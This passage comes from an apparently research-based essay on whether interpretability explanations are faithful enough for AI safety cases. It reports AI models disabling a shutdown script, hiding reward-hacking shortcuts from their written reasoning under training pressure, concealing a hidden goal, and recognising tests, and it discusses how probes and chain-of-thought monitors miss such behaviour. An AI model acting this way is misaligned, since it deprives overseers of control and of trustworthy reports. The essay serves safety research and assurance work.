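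The average also hides serious failures. In the invented case above, the explanations might have corrected 15 wrong guesses and spoiled 6 right ones, and the score would still be 0.30. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors guess wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The average score was only 6% on the data set of moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on one about diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

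### Turning activations into English

A model's own explanation is simply more output. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from the activations, so they might seem more likely to reveal what the model is really doing. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, receives a fixed instruction in which the activation takes the place of one word, and it answers with a few short paragraphs. From these alone, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the score is

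1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. This has the same form as Eshbaugh's score for linear surrogates, with 1 again meaning a perfect match. During training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error.

The score does not require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. This training alone usually brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the style of the summaries persisted afterwards. The descriptions sound plausible partly because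 the verbalizer learned to imitate plausible accounts of a model's thoughts, so their plausibility is poor evidence that they are true.

The verbalizer often gets the theme right and invents the details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. These tests all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, so they don't measure how often the verbalizer reports thoughts the model never had.

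The researchers found an indirect way to check descriptions of one such thought, the suspicion of being tested. They can't observe what Claude Opus 4.6 believes, but they can change things that ought to affect it. Descriptions mentioned a test more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for testing and less often when they weakened it. Descriptions also mentioned a test less often, or no more often, when the prompts were more realistic. On seven of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts had descriptions that mentioned a test even though the model never wrote about one. Descriptions also mentioned a test in 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing tests. This is good evidence that the descriptions track the model's suspicion, but the percentages don't measure how strong that suspicion is.

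### When the score rises and understanding does not

Critics of the pragmatic approach worry that researchers who reward whatever improves a score will stop noticing whether they have learned anything. The garbled descriptions are a clear example, because their score rose as they became useless to a reader. Even in the successful runs, writing quality fell steadily while reconstruction improved, and false claims became no rarer. Google DeepMind acknowledges the danger with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such models but miss a competent liar.

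Google DeepMind replies that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding. In one such task, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. More generally, researchers can test any explanation that predicts what will happen when someone changes a prompt or an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the hidden-goal task. The target model had learned to exploit supposed errors in the system that graded its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. AI agents with the verbalizer could trace the behaviour to its cause without seeing the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. But when agents could search just the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the verbalizer, and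 adding it made no difference.

The reply works where a task has a known answer and the researchers compare their tool with simple alternatives. It works less well for a model in real use, because nobody knows what hidden goals it has, if any. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions of such a model as hypotheses and test them by other means. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that wrongly returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a circuit-tracing method supported this. A false description does little harm in such work as long as the researchers carry out these tests.

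### What a user needs from an explanation

A user may want to predict, contest or correct a decision, and the same explanation can help with one of these but not another.

An explanation used for prediction needs to fit the cases the user will meet. A user who understands a model in this sense can say roughly what it would do if a few facts were different, without knowing anything about its activations. Mayne and colleagues report encouraging results for prediction, although their predictors were language models and not people.

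Contesting a decision often requires more than an explanation that predicts well. An applicant who thinks the bank has the wrong income on file can produce a payslip. But an applicant who suspects sex discrimination needs to know whether her sex made a difference to this refusal, and an explanation that predicts nearly every decision may still leave that out. GPT-5.2's explanation of the moral dilemma, for example, cites a neutral principle and omits the sex of the people at risk. Even if explanations improve prediction on average, they don't help the applicant when hers is misleading.

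To correct a behaviour, the user needs to find a cause they can change. Google DeepMind's researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the reasoning it wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This confirmed that their explanation had identified a cause they could change, though they never looked at the model's activations.

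A correction can also seem complete when it isn't. Nanda described to Wiblin a case in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, as if the old fact had been replaced. But the edit may only have added a much stronger signal that drowned out the old fact. Researchers later found that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". This matters to anyone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it, because an outsider can restore suppressed knowledge more easily than recreate knowledge that has been deleted.

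### Relying on a tool without knowing why it works

People can know that a tool is reliable without knowing why, as long as they use it under the conditions in which they tested it. They can use the linear probe on more prompts of the same kinds without explaining its success. Gao's worry is about kinds of prompts that haven't been tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

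Google DeepMind's answer is to keep testing on new kinds of data and to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal. This is sensible, but researchers need ideas about what the tool might be responding to in order to choose those tests. Before Smith and colleagues corrected their data, a probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harmless requests. Testing it on another thousand examples from the same sources would not have exposed the problem. The researchers found it because a feature gave them a rough idea of what separated the two classes.

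A surrogate can be useful without being a full account of the network. Suppose engineers rely on a probe to warn them before a coding agent makes an unrequested edit. They need to know that its warnings don't depend on which team filed the ticket, but they don't need to know what else the probe uses.

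## Why a safety case asks more of an explanation than a user does

The developer who looked into the billing records risked little by trusting the one-sentence surrogate for the coding agent. If it had misled her, she would have found no request in the ticket and looked elsewhere. The safety team can't check its claim this way, because the claim covers edits that the agent has not made yet. The case for holding the team to a stricter standard runs as follows:

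1. The more a mistake would cost, the more evidence a claim needs.
2. People should judge a model by its purpose, and a safety case needs an explanation that works across a whole type of use.
3. Safety cases often rest on claims that something is absent, and an instrument that misses many faults gives these little support.
4. Training can change an explanation without removing the behaviour that people hoped it would reveal.
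5. So a safety case needs stronger evidence than a user does that an explanation corresponds to what happens inside the target model.

An instrumentalist can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, arguing that a safety case needs only an instrument that works.

### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be ethically. We would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first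 atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question that way.

A team that uses statistical conventions still has to judge how much risk of error to accept. If it reports a 95% upper bound on the rate of unrequested edits, it has accepted a certain chance of being wrong, and statistics alone can't establish that 95% is the right confidence level for billing records.

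Jeffrey (1956) replied to this argument in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for, and until someone does, we can't say how much harm a mistake would do. The same probability might justify inoculating pet monkeys but not children.

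Jeffrey's rule for the action itself is to choose whatever has the greater expected value. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss if it is false. Acting is better than doing nothing when

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(G + L).

A skater who would enjoy the ice as much as they would hate a soaking has a threshold of 50%. If the developer saves one hour by trusting a correct surrogate and wastes four by trusting a wrong one, her threshold is 80%. If the company would lose 999 times as much from a wrong safety case as it gains from using the agent, its threshold is 99.9%.

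Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still has to make a value judgement. This isn't very convincing, since a person can be 80% confident of something without accepting a second hypothesis about their confidence.

The philosopher Heather Douglas has a better answer: scientists run inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. They choose methods, classify unclear observations and interpret results, and each choice can make one kind of error more likely and another less likely. In the dioxin research she discusses, pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* summarizes the point by saying that errors are weighed "in the very formulation of the evidence". In *Values in Science*,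 Douglas treats inductive risk as one reason to challenge the ideal of value-free science.

The engineers who test the coding agent face the same kind of choice. Suppose a ticket reads "please make sure the contractors can finish the audit", and the agent gives the contractors access to the billing records. If the engineers count the ticket as a request for that access, the surrogate has passed another test; otherwise, they have found an unrequested edit. Any probability they report depends on how they settled cases like this one.

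Jeffrey's advice is still good for people who publish surrogates, because the developer and the safety team can each apply their own threshold to a reported probability. They can do so sensibly only if the publishers also report how they handled the doubtful cases. But Rudner's argument still applies to the company, because it has to decide whether to use the agent.

An empiricist can agree with all of this. The team needs more confidence in whatever it relies on when the stakes are higher, but that could be confidence that the surrogate matches the agent's behaviour. Rudner's argument is about how much evidence the team needs, so it doesn't show that the evidence has to concern the agent's internal steps.

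### Judging an explanation by its purpose

The evidence a team needs depends on how it plans to use the surrogate. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, rejects the idea that scientists can confirm a model in general. They usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. If they treat a good fit with observations as evidence for the whole model, they may trust other results that it gets wrong. Parker argues that they should instead ask whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

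Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use includes the users, their method and the circumstances. For example, the developers of a storm surge model may want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to predict correctly, up to 48 hours ahead, whether the sea will exceed dangerous levels at certain places on the coast. The circumstances include a climate like today's and computers that have power. How likely success has to be depends partly on how important the purpose is, so Parker's account accommodates Rudner's point.

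The developer and the safety team use the same sentence about the same agent, but nearly everything else differs:

| | Developer | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why the agent gave contractors access to the billing records | Show that unrequested edits occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Method | Use the surrogate as a hint, then read the ticket | Use the surrogate as a premise in an argument |
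| Circumstances | One ticket, already on file | Every ticket that staff will write while the agent is in use |
| Adequacy needed | In this instance | For the whole type of use |

The surrogate's success with the billing records shows that it was adequate for the developer on that occasion, but it is very little evidence that the surrogate is adequate for the safety team's purpose. Similarly, Parker allows that a climate model can lead a scientist to the right conclusion about one warming trend even if it would often mislead her about others.

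A model that is adequate for a type of use must succeed on a wide range of occasions, and Parker thinks it is unlikely to do so by luck. If the storm surge model is reliable, part of the reason may be that it represents the physical processes accurately enough. This reasoning resembles the no-miracles argument but is more cautious, and it supports less than realists want, because a model can be accurate enough and still contain many falsehoods. Parker also notes that a purpose can include a condition on how people achieve it, such as predicting an event for roughly the right reasons. The safety team's purpose includes such a condition. The team argues that unrequested edits will stay rare because of how the agent decides, so its argument fails if the agent decides in some other way, even if the edits stay rare.

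Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, connect Parker's view to the dispute that Rudner began. They argue that scientists can accommodate ethical and practical values by including the corresponding goals in the purpose for which they assess a model. For the safety team, the goal could be "avoid missing a dangerous edit, even if that means some false alarms". Critics can examine this goal if the team states it openly.

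Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses a case in microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor test when the people who generate data are not the ones who use it. Interpretability has the same division of labour. A researcher who publishes a circuit can't know whether a developer will use it to find a bug or a safety team will build an argument on it. The researcher can at best state the conditions under which they tested the circuit. The safety team then has to show that these conditions cover its own purpose, which seems right, because the team knows what harm a mistake would do.

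### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The developer concluded that a request led to this edit. That is a claim of presence, so she needed to find only one request. According to the safety team's surrogate, the agent edits access-control files *only* when staff request it. The word "only" makes this a claim of absence as well as presence, because it implies that nothing else inside the agent triggers such edits. A safety case usually includes a claim of absence, because its top claim is that some harm will never, or almost never, happen.

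Sharkey and colleagues discuss the most ambitious version, the claim that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think that to establish this, researchers would need much better methods for dividing networks into parts and describing what the parts do. Narrower claims may be easier. If researchers could identify all the parts of a network, even rough descriptions might let them establish that none relates to biological weapons. But identifying all the parts would be hard, given that Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders recovered few of the known features.

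Claims that a mechanism is present can start from much cruder tools. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a method that can't distinguish features that detect deception from mechanisms that cause it. If the method flags both, it can still help people find the mechanisms that cause deception, because they can investigate whatever it flags.

To see how large the difference can be, suppose that 10% of coding agents like the company's have a hidden fault, and that a detector flags 1% of sound agents. The table compares the expected results for 1,000 agents if the detector catches 90% of the faulty ones and if it catches 30%.

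| | Catches 90% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Faulty agents missed | 10 | 70 |
| Sound agents flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Sound agents cleared | 891 | 891 |
| Chance of a fault if flagged | 90/99 ≈ 91% | 30/39 ≈ 77% |
| Chance of a fault if cleared | 10/901 ≈ 1% | 70/961 ≈ 7% |

The worse detector misses most faults, but an agent it flags probably has one. A clear result lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to about 7%. An unreliable instrument can therefore support a claim that a fault is present better than a claim that it is absent.

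This depends on how the instrument is unreliable. If a detector catches 90% of faulty agents but also flags 10% of sound ones, only half of the flagged agents have a fault, while a clear result still lowers the chance of one to about 1%. The detector is therefore better evidence that a fault is absent than that one is present. But false alarms are easier to deal with than misses, because a flag shows engineers where to look and they can check it with an interchange intervention or a few well-chosen tickets, whereas a miss leaves them nothing to check.

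The team also has to know the detector's catch rate. Engineers can estimate it by planting faults in test agents, but a fault that arose by accident may be harder to find than a planted one. If the team thinks catch rates of 90% and 30% are equally likely, the chance of a fault is 87% after a flag and 4% after a clear result.

Running the same detector again doesn't necessarily help either. If the 30% detector's errors were independent from one run to the next, ten clear results in a row would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.3%. But if the detector misses a fault because its autoencoder discards the relevant part of the activations, it will miss that fault every time, and repeating the test adds no evidence. To find out whether the errors are independent, the team has to know something about why the detector misses faults, and its record of hits and misses may not reveal this.

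Users sometimes need claims of absence too, as a loan applicant who suspects sex discrimination does. The stricter standard therefore applies to any claim of absence, whoever makes it. It applies to safety cases more often because they contain more such claims.

### When training acts on the explanation

Developers may train a neural network on what an explanation of it reveals, so using the explanation can change how the network behaves. Using the ideal gas law has no such effect on gas molecules.

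In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this happened by mistake. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task, but the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% and that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

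Training favours whatever earns a higher score. If a model is penalised when it writes about taking shortcuts, it can avoid the penalty by no longer taking them or by taking them without mentioning them. The second may require a smaller change, and it keeps the benefit of the shortcuts.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and separate from any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, so the behaviour itself seems to have become more common. In a comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the silence in the first run was probably not just an ordinary effect of longer training.

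If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 1,260 at the end. Disclosed shortcuts fell from 888 to about 800, while undisclosed ones rose from 112 to about 460. Someone who counted only the disclosed shortcuts would have reported an improvement of about 10%.

Reading a model's reasoning is also a way to detect shortcuts. A reader who sees only the reasoning can't find a shortcut that it doesn't mention, so the catch rate was at most 88.8% at the start and 63.6% at the end. Suppose, as before, that a tenth of the solutions contain a shortcut and that the reader wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The chance that a flagged solution contains a shortcut then falls only from 91% to 88%, but the chance that an unflagged one does rises from 1.2% to 3.9%. Training pressure of this kind therefore mainly weakens claims that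 a solution contains no shortcut.

This was one small run on written reasoning, which is part of the model's output. Activations may be harder to disguise through training. But if engineers penalized the coding agent whenever a probe warned of an unrequested edit, the agent could again avoid the penalty either by making fewer such edits or by representing them in a form the probe doesn't detect.

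A company can refuse to train on its models' explanations, and Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. That removes the direct pressure on explanations, but other development choices can also change how useful an explanation is as evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned that people's ability to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

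OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, so whether models can still be monitored through their written reasoning matters to the company's own arguments. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to deliberately control their written reasoning, which reassured people who relied on reading it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that training by reward and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability. It also found that models that are better at predicting text tend to solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their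 reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The change can also go unnoticed. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its written reasoning better than any model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

### Whether a reliable instrument is enough

Medicine seems to show that people can manage serious risks without understanding the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and they still can't fully explain why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on trials that compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't. On this view, a safety case needs to show that its instrument has worked in enough trials, and can leave scientists to study whether the instrument matches what happens inside the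 network.

The instrumentalist can add that a plausible mechanism is sometimes misleading. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived a heart attack, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial reported in 1989, patients given one of two such drugs died more often than patients given a placebo. A safety team that relies on a circuit diagram instead of testing could be misled in the same way.

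The comparison with medicine works well under certain conditions. Suppose the company keeps using the same version of the agent for the same kind of work. A probe pauses any edit that looks unrequested, and staff review every access-control edit within a day, including those the probe let through. Next month's tickets will then resemble last month's, the probe will be tested thousands of times, and staff will find each of its failures. If the record grows long enough to support the claimed rate, which takes hundreds of thousands of tasks, the team doesn't need to know why the probe works.

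Most safety cases for advanced AI can't count on such conditions. Developers replace their models often, and a new version differs from the last more than one patient differs from the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, presents the rigour of aviation and nuclear safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The instruments are changing as well. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

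Medicine has had trouble with changed conditions too. Doctors in the late 1950s gave thalidomide to pregnant women, on whom nobody had properly tested it, and thousands of children were born with damaged limbs. Antibiotics are a closer parallel to Google's training run, because using them favours the bacteria they fail to kill. People discovered both problems because doctors could see the children's injuries and the infections that didn't clear up.

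Nobody may notice when a detector misses a fault in an AI model. The detector gives the same all-clear whether the agent is sound or the detector has failed, and the fault may appear only on a rare kind of ticket. A diagnostic test is a better comparison here than a drug. Doctors can learn how often a scan misses a tumour by comparing scans with tissue samples from the same patients. Researchers looking for hidden faults in a network can make this kind of check only with faults they planted themselves. Behaviour during tests can't fill this gap if the model recognizes that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

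A company that can't meet the conditions can instead depend less on the instrument. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, notes that uncertainty in measuring risk makes large safety margins necessary. The safety team could claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 and persuade the company to limit what the agent can reach. Or the company could require a person to approve every access-control edit, so that a failure of the probe would matter much less. These are good engineering choices, and an instrumentalist can recommend them without any theory of the agent's internals. Both have drawbacks, though, and requiring approval works only as long as the reviewers can recognize a bad edit.

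Without such a margin, the team has to understand what its instrument responds to well enough to predict which changes, such as putting the security team in charge of the website, would make last year's record a poor guide.

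## Judging whether an explanation is true enough for a decision

Nobody can give the safety team a complete and accurate account of how its coding agent decides, but the team can still ask for more than a good track record. It can accept an explanation that is false in places as part of a safety case, provided the explanation's makers state where it is false and show that the inaccuracies don't affect the team's decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin developed the theory behind this approach, and safety engineers have begun to turn it into a procedure.

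### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Elgin argued in *True Enough* (2017) that inquiry aims at understanding more than at knowledge. For her, people understand a topic when they accept a connected body of information about it that rests on facts and responds to evidence. They must also be able to use that information to draw further conclusions and perhaps to act, not just recite it. The statements that make up the information need only be true enough, meaning close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand.

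A felicitous falsehood is an inaccurate representation that improves understanding because of its inaccuracy. It does so by exemplifying a feature, as a paint sample exemplifies a colour but not a size or shape. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) gives the example of diagrams of the earth's orbit, which exaggerate the ellipse because the real orbit is almost a circle. A student who knows that the diagram exemplifies only the kind of curve learns something true from it, but would get a badly wrong answer by measuring it to find out how much the earth's distance from the sun varies. Using a model well therefore includes knowing which conclusions to draw from it.

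Elgin thinks that scientists often should leave details out, not just that they may. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together. They leave out how any particular species breeds, and they apply to starfish and molluscs as well as to foxes and rabbits. A separate, accurate account of each pair would explain that pair better but would hide the pattern the pairs share.

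She also judges accounts as wholes. An acceptable account is in reflective equilibrium, meaning that each part is reasonable in light of the others and the whole is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. The review *True Enough* (de Regt, 2018) recounts one of her examples, the theft of a student's Latin book. No witness is reliable alone, but their statements support one another well enough for people to accept the resulting story.

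Elgin requires the parts of an account to agree with each other and the account to be tethered to the phenomena it concerns. But she denies that truth is the only acceptable tether, and de Regt finds her vague about what role this leaves for truth. A safety team has to be specific about that role, because the agent's edits don't depend on how well the team's beliefs fit together.

### Whether the falsehood explains anything

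Five years before Sullivan proposed her test for surrogates, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argued that the false part of an idealization contributes only convenience. They apply three steps to the ideal gas law:

1. Downplaying: the assumption that molecules don't interact makes the calculation easier and draws attention to the fact that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas.
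2. De-idealizing: physicists can reach the same conclusion without the falsehood. The virial equation adds terms to the ideal gas law for interactions between pairs of molecules, triplets and so on, and these terms almost vanish in a thin gas.
3. Demythologizing: the falsehood gives the right answer only because the accurate calculation gives it too. If the extra terms had stayed large, the idealization would have led physicists to ignore something important.

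They add that a falsehood can lead people to a truth without explaining anything. In their example, people can recognize that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that the molecules are a community that has banished Einstein. They also warn that people confuse a model that is easy to follow with one that helps them understand the phenomenon, even though many crackpot theories are easy to follow.

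Elgin's defence of simple models can serve as a reply. Physicists have the virial equation but still use the ideal gas law, because including the extra terms implies that they matter. Readers then wonder what the terms are for and find it harder to see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan and Khalifa would call this convenience too. Other philosophers take positions in between. Lawler holds that falsehoods make understanding possible, but that only the truths people extract from them are part of what they understand. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* interprets Elgin herself as giving falsehoods only instrumental value.

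A safety case doesn't need to settle this dispute. A manager can't responsibly rely on an explanation they can't follow, so convenience matters however philosophers classify it. Sullivan and Khalifa's second and third steps are useful even if Elgin is right, because they show that the team needs evidence that a more accurate account would support the same conclusion. Engineers can get that evidence for the coding agent by restoring omitted factors to its tickets.

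### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety cases. The builders justify each step of the argument with a side-claim, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and assess whatever doubt remains. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) matched these parts to Elgin's theory. He worries that companies under pressure to move fast, and increasingly helped by AI, will produce safety documents that look coherent but that nobody understands. People also often overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain step by step how it works.

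Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, developed this into a procedure. The experts who build a case also write an Understanding Basis, which justifies the claim that the case contains enough understanding for the decision. They make four checks:

- Tethering: does the evidence bear on the claim, and is its source trustworthy?
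- Internal coherence: do the parts of the case support one another, use terms consistently and survive the search for defeaters?
- External coherence: does the case agree with similar cases and with what other fields know, and can the experts explain any surprising difference?
- Felicitous falsehoods: which simplifications does the case rely on, and is each one true enough?

For the last check, the experts have to distinguish a felicitous falsehood from a useful assumption. People accept a useful assumption in order to reason, and it may well be true. For example, the safety team might assume that next quarter's tickets will resemble last quarter's. A felicitous falsehood is deliberately inaccurate. The statement "Every ticket either requests a change to permissions or doesn't" is false, because staff write vague tickets, but it helps people see what the agent is supposed to respond to.

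An assumption and an idealization need different support. For an assumption, the team should look for evidence that it is true or plan for the possibility that it isn't. For an idealization, which is already known to be false, the team has to find out how large an error it causes and in which direction. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers can know this fully for a simple system they can test directly. For a system that nobody can test exhaustively, they know it only for the conditions they have tested, and beyond those they rely on the idealization.

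The person making the decision writes a second document, a Personal Understanding Statement, which includes a list of what they don't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it and, separately, whether the decision depends on understanding it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they must close the gap, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. They also take tests of whether they can explain the case, reason about it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. In one test, an expert plants an error in the case and the decision-maker tries to find it.

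### A trial at an invented robotics company

Barrett and colleagues spent twelve weeks trying the method on RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The claim in its safety case is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months of use. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

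The team started from a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. That case argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. The team found four simplifications in it that might have been felicitous falsehoods:

- Stealth in an AI is equivalent to stealth in a human.
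- Oversight that works on human employees works equally well on an AI.
- Awareness of one's situation consists of three listed components.
- A model without stealth and awareness of its situation can't cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four qualified. Three lacked evidence, so the team recorded them as defeaters. The team withdrew the fourth, about oversight, which was too imprecise for any measurement to count against it, and proposed replacing it with controls that don't require a human reviewer to outwit the agent. For example, several tools that the agent can't alter would check all of its code before the company used it.

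The team also drew on other fields, and government guidance on disloyal employees helped it notice that its case did not cover the possibility of an AI manipulating staff. The team eventually changed the decision RobotCorp would make, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls.

The trial is good evidence that the search for falsehoods can expose weak premises. It gives no example of a falsehood that passed in RobotCorp's case. Nobody had gathered the evidence for the new controls, and the case was too immature for an analysis of the remaining doubt. The team devised the tests of personal understanding, but nobody took them, so the trial can't show whether they detect shallow understanding.

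Filling in the registers did lead team members to admit gaps in their understanding. One had no idea where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. Another understood only the role of Gemini's internal architecture and recorded that the decision did not depend on knowing more. That was reasonable because RobotCorp planned to rely on checking the code and on physical limits built into the robots. A team whose argument relies on a surrogate for the agent's reasoning couldn't dismiss the agent's internals so easily.

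Barrett and colleagues also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book claims that people should model AIs trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as seeking power. Barrett and colleagues were more generous here and classified this claim as a felicitous falsehood. This label doesn't fit their own definition well, since many people who make the claim think it is true. The claim is better treated as a disputed hypothesis, because calling it a felicitous falsehood can let people accept it without the evidence it needs.

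### An entry for the coding agent

The following entry is an invented example of how the company's safety team might apply Barrett and colleagues' method to its one-sentence surrogate. Barrett and colleagues did not test an interpretability surrogate.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent edits access-control files only when staff request it in the ticket. |
| Use | A premise for the claim that unrequested edits occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks. |
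| Range | The current version of the agent, working on tickets from the company's own form after software has removed any quoted text. |
| First distortion | The surrogate treats every ticket as either a request or not. On vague tickets, about 1 in 1,000, it may predict too many edits or too few. |
| Second distortion | The surrogate ignores old requests quoted in a ticket. If the software fails to remove one, the surrogate predicts too few edits. |
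| Evidence | 1,500 tests on vague tickets produced no unrequested edit. The software removed all of 300 quoted requests. Interchange interventions and deletions separated the effect of the request from that of the security team's name. |
| Defeaters | The agent responds to the security team's name. The feature labelled "permission request" stands for something else. A second path can trigger edits by itself. |
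| Grounds for withdrawal | The agent makes an unrequested edit on a clearly worded ticket within the range, or inserting only the security team's name triggers an edit. The team also suspends the entry whenever the company changes the agent's model, tools or permissions. |

The dangerous error is predicting too few edits, so the team has to bound it. With no failures in 1,500 tests, the 95% upper bound on unrequested edits is 1 in 500 vague tickets. Since 1 ticket in 1,000 is vague, these add at most 2 unrequested edits per million tasks. Quoted requests that would trigger an unwanted edit occur in 1 ticket in 10,000. The 300 successful removals give an upper bound of 1 failure in 100, which adds at most 1 edit per million. Together, the two known distortions account for at most 3 of the 10 edits per million that the top claim allows.

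That leaves 7 per million for clearly worded tickets. Establishing this rate by testing alone would take about 430,000 tests without a failure, so on these tickets the team relies instead on its evidence about how the agent decides. The team could bound the error from the two declared falsehoods with 1,800 tests, but the argument depends mostly on the word "only" being true. If the agent actually responds to the security team's name, the team can't just list that as a third distortion, because the claim is then false on the tickets for which the team needs it.

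The manager who approves the case could add two items to the register. She may not know how the engineers trained the sparse autoencoder, but this doesn't affect her decision if the interventions support the feature's label. She may also not understand why those interventions rule out the security team's name for the feature. Her decision depends on that, so she needs an explanation or a good reason to trust the engineers' judgement.

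### How much confidence the case deserves

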